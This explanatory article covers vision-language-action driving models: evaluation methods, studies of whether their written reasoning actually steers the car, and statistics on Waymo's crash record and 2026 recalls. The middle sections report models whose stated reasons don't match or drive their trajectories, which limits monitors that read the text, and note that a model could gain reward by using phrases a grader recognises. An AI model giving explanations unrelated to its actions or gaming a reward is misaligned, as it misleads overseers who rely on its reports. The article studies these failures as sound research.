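Open-loop tests can't show any of this, because a mistake in one plan never affects the input to the next. A model can also score well on them by relying on the car's own motion instead of the images, the shortcut mentioned earlier. Hwang and colleagues report average errors on nuScenes, where a model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. EMMA's error was 0.32 meters. The error was 0.35 meters for Ego-MLP, a small network that receives data on the car's own motion but no camera images, and 0.66 meters for UniAD, an end-to-end system that does use cameras.

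Closed-loop tests expose this shortcut. Zhou and colleagues list results for AD-MLP, a network of the same kind, on a benchmark of 44 types of interactive scene in the CARLA simulator. AD-MLP completed no routes successfully, while UniAD completed 16 percent and AutoVLA 58 percent. The camera-based system that had looked twice as bad in the open-loop test was clearly better at driving in the simulator.

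*AutoVLA-D* offers a closer comparison, between versions of one system with and without the draft in motion tokens. Both had an average open-loop error of 0.30 meters on nuScenes. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts the car on course for a collision, the version without the draft crashed in 68 percent of runs and the version with it in 39 percent. The models in the simulator had three camera views instead of one, so they weren't exactly the ones from the open-loop test.

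An average error also doesn't show where in a plan the error occurs. Two five-second plans for stopping behind a truck can both have an average error of half a meter. One stays half a meter to the left of the recorded path throughout, in an otherwise empty lane. The other follows the recorded path exactly for four seconds, then is an average of 2.5 meters too far forward during the last second and hits the truck. A plan can also lose points for differing from the recorded path even when it is equally good, for instance if it passes an obstacle on the other side.

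Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, fall between the two kinds. NAVSIM simulates what a plan would do over the next few seconds, but the other road users don't react to it. Zhou and colleagues call this open-loop, while *AutoVLA-D* calls it "non-reactive closed-loop". The NAVSIM scores above are therefore better evidence about collisions than a plain distance error, but they don't measure how a car recovers from earlier mistakes.

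Waymo compares testing on recorded drives to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. The company considers such tests insufficient and relies on large-scale simulations in which other road users react. Hwang and colleagues note that for a system like EMMA, the simulator also has to generate new camera images as the car moves, which can take far more computing power than simulating only the traffic. Open-loop tests are still useful for quickly discarding bad models.

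### Training in a closed loop

A VLA that writes its trajectory as tokens can accumulate errors within a plan as well as between plans. Ordinary training covers neither well, because it teaches the model to predict the next token after a correct beginning. After this kind of training, Zhou and colleagues found that errors had built up from token to token in some of AutoVLA's plans. They then used reinforcement learning to reward complete plans that the model had generated itself, and its NAVSIM score rose from 80.5 to 89.1.

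That training still started each plan from a recorded scene, so the model never had to deal with the results of its previous plan. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA added reinforcement learning in AlpaGym, a closed-loop training system. The company reports that this improved "closed-loop driving performance" by 48.9 percent over the best version of the model trained without AlpaGym.

This is a relative improvement in how well the model drove in simulation, so it doesn't mean 48.9 percent fewer crashes. If the measure was distance between incidents, as in the AlpaSim score, a 48.9 percent increase would mean about a third fewer incidents per kilometer. The improvement is much larger than the gain from written reasoning in Alpamayo-R1's open-loop tests, although the two percentages measure different things.

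This approach replaces the expert who labels every situation in DAgger with a simulator and a reward. The car learns to recover only from errors that the simulator can reproduce. If every simulated road is dry, the car can take the 50-meter bend at 15 meters per second thousands of times without learning that it would slide off on snow.

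## Whether the written reasoning steers the car

Alpamayo-R1 planned better after NVIDIA trained it to write out its reasoning. That improvement doesn't show whether the reasoning it writes at a particular intersection affects what the car does there. The training may have taught the model to detect the relevant parts of a scene, so that it could now choose the same path without writing anything.

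Suppose a car displays "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down," and then slows down. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that anyone who takes this sentence as an explanation assumes both that the trajectory depended on the sentence and that the pedestrian was a cause of the slowing.

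If the trajectory doesn't depend on the text, a monitor can't check the path by reading the text. People will also predict the car's behavior wrongly if the text names the wrong cause. Suppose the text names a pedestrian as the reason the car slowed, but the car actually slowed because the vehicle ahead braked. With no vehicle ahead, it might not slow for a pedestrian.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves the driving and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

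### Driving without the text

The simplest test is to take the reasoning away. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, collected about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real drives, and had GPT-4.1 explain what the human driver did in each. They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter VLM on different parts of this material and scored each version's plans for the next three seconds:

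| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images, current motion, route data, written reasoning | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images, route data, written reasoning | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Images, written reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

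Leaving out the reasoning hardly affected planning, while leaving out the motion and route data made it much worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and doesn't cause the plan.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Leaving out the images made no difference either, so the test gives a model little chance to benefit from reasoning about the scene. Most of the open-loop loss came from removing data on the car's current motion, which we'd expect to hurt any planner. After three seconds, a car traveling at 15 meters per second is 15 meters farther along than one traveling at 10, and reasoning about the scene can't supply the missing speed.

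Two of their other tests are harder to explain away. In one, they replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible decision from another scene, then let the model write its trajectory. The open-loop score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4, though a model that followed its text would have done much worse.

In the other, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a merge to the left looked like a merge to the right. A version of the model with additional reinforcement learning then reversed its planned maneuver, but its text still supported the original direction. Song and colleagues found this contradiction in every sample they inspected. These models clearly planned from the car's recent motion, regardless of what they wrote.

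### Changing what the text says

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on four VLAs that other groups had released: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the images the same, edited the model's own text, and had the model produce a new trajectory. Any change of wording might shift a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

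*D* is the average distance between the trajectories that result from the two texts. If the edit moves the path by 0.9 meters and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 meters. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the averages in meters:

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
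| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |
| ORION (other scenes) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

"Rewritten" means that another language model changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". "Negated" means that text from a fixed template described the maneuver as unnecessary. The largest effect among the edits that changed the decision is 0.64 meters, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text and the driving are weakly connected.

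Whether a fifth is small depends on the edit. Moving a car over within its lane shifts it by perhaps 1.5 meters, so if a model fully followed a switch from left to right, its endpoint would move about 3 meters. Alpamayo 1.5's endpoint moved 2.1 meters on average, which is fairly close to that. But a car that brakes at 1 meter per second squared for 6.4 seconds ends up 20 meters short of one that keeps its speed. If many of the edits changed "slow down" to "keep speed", an average of 2.1 meters means those edits mostly had little effect. The distance the path would have moved if the car had followed the new text would be a better baseline than the effect of blanking the cameras.

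The differences between models are easier to interpret. Changing ORION's written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA reacted most when the text was missing, and much less when its content changed. By contrast, false text shifted Alpamayo 1.5's path, but deleting the text mattered no more than rewording it. The model's own text evidently adds little that the trajectory decoder couldn't already get from the images.

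The intervention tests in *VLADriveBench* give consistent results for two of these models. Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its actions, even though the two often don't match. ORION's text matches its actions well but has no effect on them. Checking only whether text and actions match would therefore have identified the wrong model as the one whose text steers the car.

A model's stated reason and its trajectory can agree because they share a cause. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's camera images in eight ways and found that the disturbances that most often changed the stated reason also changed the trajectory most, with a correlation of 0.99. But fog in the images can alter the reason and the trajectory separately, so even a correlation this high doesn't show that one produced the other.

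### "Nudge left" on a road that bends right

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unaltered text with its path. They took the scenes in which the text gave a definite direction, left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

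The shape of the road could partly explain the poor result for the Alpamayo models. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin was sticking into the lane. The path ended 6.58 meters to the right of where the car had been pointing, because the lane curved right. Relative to the center of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 meters on the right to 0.54 meters on the left, as the text said it would. A test that uses only the endpoint, apparently measured from the car's initial heading, would count this as a contradiction.

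Very little curvature is enough. Over a distance *s*, a road with radius *R* shifts sideways by about *s*²/(2*R*). At 10 meters per second, a car covers 64 meters in 6.4 seconds, so a 1.5-meter nudge disappears if

*R* = 64² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1,400 m

Most drivers would call such a road straight. If the car starts one degree off its lane's direction, that adds another 1.1 meters of error.

Some roads bend left and others right, so curves should scatter the endpoints of the paths without completely hiding a real difference between "left" and "right". If Alpamayo 1.5 nudged in the direction given in its written reasoning, its "left" paths should typically end a few meters to the left of its "right" paths. Manalu and colleagues found a gap of 0.01 meters between the medians. But with only 155 scenes, and endpoints that vary by, say, 10 meters from road to road, chance alone would shift that gap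 by about 2 meters. Curvature could therefore account for much of the result, but confirming this would require measuring the same paths against their lanes.

AutoVLA may have done better because its test was easier. The medians of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 meters apart, which suggests that the paths were turns and lane changes, where a slight bend matters less. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and a model instructed to turn left can write "left" and steer left without either causing the other. This would explain why AutoVLA's path agreed with its text so often but hardly changed when the text did.

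Yu, Feng and Elbaum had people who could see the lane judge whether each text matched the car's path. Of 100 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 that the judges considered sound, 74 matched. The sample includes easy cases such as "keep lane", so this figure isn't a corrected version of 71 out of 155. The choice of reference affected the results of a related test. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly reported a mismatch in 15 of the 74 matching pairs when it received only raw coordinates, and in 4 when the position of the lane was added.

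### Whether the text names the real cause

To test whether the reasons respond to the scene, Manalu and colleagues digitally erased the object a model had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never treated the missing object as present. This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass, since the model only had to stop mentioning an object that was no longer visible. The trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

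The written reasons are often wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum judged 50 of 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 unreliable. Of those 50, 43 relied on something the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 texts about lane changes were reliable, compared with 40 of 52 about following another vehicle. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the error rate in ordinary driving is probably lower.

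An explanation can describe the scene accurately and still name the wrong cause, as when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk but the car is slowing for something else. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell what caused a car's action from what was merely present. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a parked car and a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk. The car proceeds because the light is green, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The benchmark includes questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

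They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose VLMs on 7,285 of these questions. The best, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6 percent right, while random guessing would score 45.8 percent. Four driving models did worse than guessing. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, got 36.9 percent, 34 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which Chembu and colleagues paired it with. Some of that gap may reflect a reduced ability to answer questions, because the benchmark counted unreadable answers as wrong and Alpamayo's training focused on short explanations of its own driving.

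Across all 13 models, accuracy on the questions was only weakly correlated with trajectory error (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA, for example, had the smallest error, 0.68 meters, but came seventh on the questions. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a useful relationship might still exist. The comparison also can't show whether a given model's reasoning affects its own path. Chembu and colleagues looked at this directly in one scene, where contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory unchanged. Manalu and colleagues found that reasoning did affect the same model's path over 349 recorded events, which is much stronger evidence.

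### Bad driving or a bad explanation

A car can drive well without following the text it writes, just as end-to-end systems that write no text can. When the text is wrong, ignoring it is safer. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. In *Drive the Thoughts*, the judges considered 42 of the 50 paths with unreliable texts to be safe, and a car that followed every sentence it wrote would probably have done worse.

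If the driving depends only weakly on the text, that is therefore evidence that the text explains the driving poorly, but only indirect evidence that the car drives poorly. The weak dependence is still a problem, because engineers can't fix the driving by correcting the text. If an engineer teaches AutoVLA to write "yield to the officer", it might write this and still fail to yield.

A mismatch between the text and the path can still be a useful warning. Among the 100 reliable texts, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it disagreed with the text, and in only 2 of the 74 where it agreed. This makes sense even if the text has no influence on the path, because when the text correctly says to stop and the path continues, the path is wrong.

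The best automatic check, Opus 5.5 with lane data, flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. People had removed the unreliable texts before this test. Nobody would do that in a moving car, so a mismatch between the text and the path could just as well mean that the text was wrong.

### Training the text and the path to agree

*Alpamayo-R1* gives the strongest evidence that reasoning matters. Learning to give reasons cut the error of a small version of the model in difficult scenes by 12 percent, from 0.994 to 0.868 meters. A version that learned only to name its maneuvers reached 0.928, so about half of the improvement came with naming the maneuver and the rest with explaining it. The additional improvement suggests that the reasons affect the path the model chooses.

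Writing reasons may improve what the network learns, even if the network doesn't use them on the road. This would fit the deletion test, in which removing Alpamayo 1.5's text barely changed its path. But that test measured how far the path moved, and a small shift could still matter in a few critical scenes.

NVIDIA also trained the text and the path to agree. During reinforcement learning, software translated each trajectory into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", extracted the intended behavior from the text, and gave a reward of 1 if the two matched in both steering and speed. Otherwise the reward was 0. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

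| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Agreement with path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning improved the explanations but made them match the driving less well. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanations and the driving raised the match from 0.62 to 0.85 and also made the path more accurate.

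NVIDIA trained and graded the model with the same kind of rule, which weakens the agreement score as evidence. Text that the software couldn't interpret earned 0, so the model could gain points by using phrases the software recognized. Yu, Feng and Elbaum built a similar rule-based check with the same set of actions and compared its results with human judgments. It caught only 9 of 26 mismatches and raised false alarms on 13 of 74 matching pairs. NVIDIA's version may work better, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that people would see an equal rise in agreement. The lower path error is more convincing, since rewording the reasoning can't produce it.

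Manalu and colleagues say the released Alpamayo-R1 checkpoint was trained only by imitation, without the reinforcement learning step, so its result of 59 out of 121 can't show whether training for agreement works. They describe Alpamayo 1.5 as the same architecture with reinforcement learning added. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.60 meters, compared with 0.10 meters for the older model, so the additional training may well have given the text more influence. It didn't improve the left-right result, though the problem with curves affects that result.

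Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's planned path without improving its written reasoning. For 200 scenes, Foutter and colleagues had a person compare the reasoning that Alpamayo models wrote before and after this training. The model often planned better after training, even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

They then trained a separate critic model, Pinocchio, to check five links in another planner's output: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the named maneuver fits the justification, and the path fits both the maneuver and the justification. All five must hold, which is a strict standard. If each link independently held 90 percent of the time, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time.

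After training with the critic's judgments as a reward, 61 percent of the planner's outputs in German test scenes passed all five checks, compared with 43 percent after training on path accuracy alone. The average path error was about 4 percent higher. Foutter and colleagues show that an output must pass these checks if the model used the text to choose its path, but passing doesn't prove that it did, because the network could compute the path some other way and produce text to match.

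The researchers expected the benefit to appear in rare situations, so they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The planner trained with the critic produced a suitable path in 32 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the one trained on path accuracy and 15 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The reasoning and the path were both right and fit together in only five scenes (7.6 percent) for the critic-trained planner and three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes.

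### Reasoning without words

Some designers avoid the gap between the model's written reasoning and the car's motion by having the model reason in a form other than text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, the September 2026 survey, argues that language groups things differently than driving does. The words "trash bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, but a car has to avoid both objects in much the same way.

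Language is still the dominant form of reasoning among the 130 methods in the survey, but some systems use other forms. FSDrive generates a picture of the future scene before it plans. Other systems predict occupancy, a map of the space that objects will fill. World4Drive uses internal vectors to simulate how the scene would develop under different intentions, and DynVLA compresses the expected motion of the car and its surroundings into a short series of codes. OneVL, which doesn't write out its reasoning while driving, scored 88.84 on the NAVSIM benchmark and needed 4.46 seconds. A version that did write it out scored 88.29 and needed 6.58 seconds.

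Reasoning in the form of vectors, codes or predicted images can include distances and speeds that a sentence leaves out, so it may be easier to turn into motion. People can't read the vectors or codes, but an engineer can look at a predicted image, and software can compare it with what the cameras record a second later.

However, a planner can ignore a picture as easily as a sentence. The survey calls for the same kind of test for every form of reasoning: changing a relevant part should predictably change the action, and changing an irrelevant part should not. It reports no such tests and doesn't claim that any form steers a car better than text.

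The survey also suggests that future systems may need two forms of reasoning, a compact internal one for control and a readable one for people. The readable text might then play no part in choosing the path, so engineers would have to check separately that it describes the choice correctly. If a car enters an intersection on red and its written explanation is that an officer waved it through, they could erase the officer from the recorded images and run the system again to see whether it still chooses to enter, which would mean the officer wasn't the reason.

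## How rarely a driving system may fail

Erasing an officer from a recording can show why a car made one decision, but not whether the car makes such mistakes too often. The usual standard is how often human drivers crash, and their serious crashes are very rare per mile driven.

### From deaths per mile to errors per cycle

About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one for every 91 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate, 0.99, for the first quarter of 2026, but a full-year rate is more representative because driving conditions change with the seasons.

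At 30 miles per hour, 100 million miles take about 3.3 million hours. A system that plans ten times a second goes through

(10⁸ / 30) × 3,600 × 10 = 1.2 × 10¹¹

planning cycles in that time. The human rate therefore corresponds to about one death per 110 billion cycles.

A limit of one planner error in 110 billion cycles would apply only if every bad cycle killed somebody. Most do no harm, so a planner may make errors more often than that, and the calculation doesn't rule out VLMs that get several percent of their answers wrong.

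A planner that produces a bad plan at random in one cycle out of a million would produce 120,000 bad plans in 100 million miles at 30 miles per hour. The car would recover from nearly all of them, because it travels only 1.3 meters before a new plan replaces the bad one.

Errors usually come in runs, though, because each camera image is almost the same as the one before. If the same 120,000 bad cycles come in runs of 50, there are only 2,400 episodes, but each lasts five seconds, in which the car travels 67 meters. This makes the car far more dangerous, even though the error rate per cycle is the same.

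Where the errors happen also matters. Suppose a bad plan could hurt somebody in only 1 percent of cycles, such as those near a crosswalk or oncoming traffic. If the 120,000 errors are spread evenly, 1,200 of them fall in those cycles, but if cones, crowds and hand signals cause the errors, most of them could fall there. We therefore can't convert a limit on deaths per mile into a limit on errors per cycle without knowing how long errors last, where they happen and how often the car recovers.

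### How many miles it takes to prove a rate

Engineers could skip the cycles and count deaths or crashes directly. Suppose a fleet has a constant crash rate of *λ* per mile and its crashes are independent of one another. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a crash is

*P*(no crash) = *e*^(−*λn*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *λ*:

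*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a record this long with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles without a death to show in this way that its death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the slightly lower death rate of the time and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for developers to estimate that rate to within 20 percent. Kalra and Paddock concluded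 that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone before they put the cars into service.

Waymo's cars have since driven about the smaller of these distances without a human driver. Their total passed 170 million miles in December 2025, 220 million in March 2026 and 270 million in June. Driving 8.8 billion miles would still take 44 years at about 50 million miles a quarter.

If none of the crashes in 270 million miles had been fatal, the upper bound would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would replace the 3 in the formula with about 4.7 and raise the bound to 1.76. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the death rate alone is lower than the human average.

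The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose each version drives for a month and covers about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. It takes fewer miles to test whether a system has a lower rate of more common events. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 0.22 per million miles in the areas it serves, so about 14 million miles without such a crash are enough to show a lower rate.

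### Why test scores don't give a crash rate

Driving even 14 million miles to evaluate each new language model is impractical, but a benchmark score is no substitute because it doesn't predict the crash rate. For example, human experts got 3.9 percent of the questions in WaymoQA wrong, yet Waymo estimates that human drivers in its service areas have only about four injury crashes per million miles.

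Several steps separate a wrong answer from a crash:

crashes per mile = Σₛ *f*ₛ × *e*ₛ × *m*ₛ × *c*ₛ

The sum runs over kinds of situation *s*. For each kind, *f* is how many times per mile the car meets it, *e* is the probability that the model misjudges it, *m* is the probability that the misjudgment changes the car's motion for the worse, and *c* is the probability that the changed motion ends in a crash.

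Suppose a model correctly reads an officer's signals 90 percent of the time, and a car meets such an officer once every 10,000 miles. The model then misreads an officer once every 100,000 miles. If one misreading in ten changes the car's path, and one such change in a hundred leads to a crash, the car crashes once every 100 million miles. If half the misreadings change the path and a fifth of those changes lead to a crash, the same 90 percent score means one crash every million miles.

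A benchmark measures something like *e*, but averaged over questions that researchers chose, often because they are difficult or interesting. It usually counts all wrong answers equally, although stopping unnecessarily for an officer is much less dangerous than driving into cross traffic. In CausalDriveBench, accuracy on questions was only weakly related to error in the planned path, which is itself an indirect measure of crash risk.

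Engineers could measure the missing quantities. Fleet records show how often each situation occurs. Experiments like those of Manalu and colleagues, which change a model's answer and record the trajectory, estimate *m*. Closed-loop simulation with road users who react can estimate *c*. For *e*, testers should count whole encounters instead of single images, because ten wrong answers about the same officer in one second amount to one misjudgment. Engineers would then have to compare the predicted number of crashes or near misses with the number that occur on the road.

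Even without all this, a score can help compare two versions of one system. If nothing else changes, halving how often the system misreads officers halves the crashes those misreadings cause. That is a strong assumption, because a new model may also make different kinds of mistakes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the largest published record of driving without a person at the wheel. In a post of September 24, 2026, Waymo compares more than 270 million miles driven by its cars in five metropolitan areas with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 percent lower, and those involving cyclists were 86 percent lower. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), an update covering driving through March, also reports 82 percent fewer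 crashes in which an airbag deployed.

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights the human rate toward the parts of each county where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

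The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the human total, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one vehicle from the Waymo fleet. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. According to Waymo, the national rate for 2022 was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number as the human benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet's relative crash rate look about 1.7 times as high as using the second.

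Waymo's detailed results to December 2025 cover 170.7 million miles in four areas. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 38 | 92% | 77–98% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 48 | 278 | 83% | 77–87% |
| Any reported injury | 122 | 666 | 82% | 78–85% |

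The intervals assume that crashes are independent, as Waymo does, and that the human crash rate is known exactly. The second assumption changes the intervals little, because people drive billions of miles in these areas, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. A fleet that averages one or eight serious crashes over the same distance could easily have three, so the interval for serious crashes is wide even though their reduction is the largest.

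The choice of human benchmark is harder to account for. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it is based on national data and may not fit these cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are in those two comparisons.

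The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo pools data from all its software versions, so an older version's good record can hide problems in a new one.

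Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and journals have published its method after peer review. More importantly, the gap is so large that, even at the pessimistic end of the interval, the human benchmark would have to be more than four times too high for the advantage in serious crashes to disappear. On city streets, Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average human driver.

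The advantage of Waymo's cars varies with the type of crash, however. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, they had 10 injury crashes against an expected 262, a reduction of 96 percent. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 57 against an expected 102, a reduction of 44 percent. Front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of their injury crashes, though the figures don't show how often the Waymo was in front.

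### Closed lanes, school buses and police directions

None of Waymo's crash types covers closed lanes or intersections where an officer directs traffic. The company's cars failed repeatedly in both during 2026.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first closed-lane incidents, which happened in Phoenix. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working.

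Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between June 16 and 29, it installed new software that was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25, and public freeway rides returned in late July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported.

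The problem came back on November 5, when three cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers adds that it drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

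California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had continued despite the earlier restriction and fixes. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed its closed-lane recall on November 19.

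Waymo filed the recall over police directions the same day. It had already finished updating the software on November 6, according to Claims Journal. It is too early to know how well that update works.

An earlier fix for a different situation gives some reason for caution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

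Eleven closed-lane incidents this fall ended without a collision, but that is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. If they were independent, the chance of a collision in each could still be as high as 24 percent, since at that rate eleven in a row would end without one about 5 percent of the time. Several happened on the same day, so they weren't fully independent, which makes the evidence weaker still. Waymo can fairly reply that nobody was hurt and that its cars avoided hundreds of injury crashes elsewhere, but the people most at risk in these incidents were road workers, who hadn't chosen to ride in a robotaxi.

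### What a good average can hide

None of these incidents affects Waymo's safety comparison. It excludes freeways and counts a crash only if the Waymo made contact with something, so passing a school bus without hitting anything isn't counted.

Even a situation that did cause crashes could barely change the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 leads past a person directing traffic, and human drivers have ten times their usual rate of serious crashes there, or 2.2 per million miles. Now suppose the robotaxis are 20 times worse than people in this situation, with 44 per million. Averaged over all miles, that adds

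44 × (1 / 10,000) = 0.0044 serious crashes per million miles

to a total of about 0.018. The company would report 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers instead of 92 percent.

More driving would expose such a weakness only slowly. In 270 million miles, the cars would have driven 27,000 miles in this situation. If they had no serious crashes there, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 / 27,000, or 111 serious crashes per million miles. That is 50 times the assumed human rate, so even a perfect record couldn't rule out that the cars were 20 times worse than human drivers.

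Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake, as the seven that entered closed lanes on May 18 may have done. The confidence intervals above treat crashes as independent, so they are too narrow if one misunderstanding can cause several crashes in a night.

Advocates of language models expect them to help in situations such as closed lanes, stopped school buses and officers' signals, where the car must understand what an object or gesture means. A cone is easy to detect, but the car also has to understand that a row of cones closes the lane. Waymo already uses a VLM for hints about some unusual scenes, but its recall report on the earlier construction-zone incidents doesn't mention one. The incidents therefore don't show that a VLM performed badly, or that one would have prevented them.

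Better reasoning might help with some of the causes Waymo gave in that report. In some cases the software failed to recognize the construction zone, and a model that understands signs and cones might do better. In others it wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A language model might resolve that conflict between goals more sensibly, but so might a better rule in the planner. For planned closures, a reliable list of the ramps closed each night could work better than either, and Waymo's fix included improving how it identifies such closures in advance.

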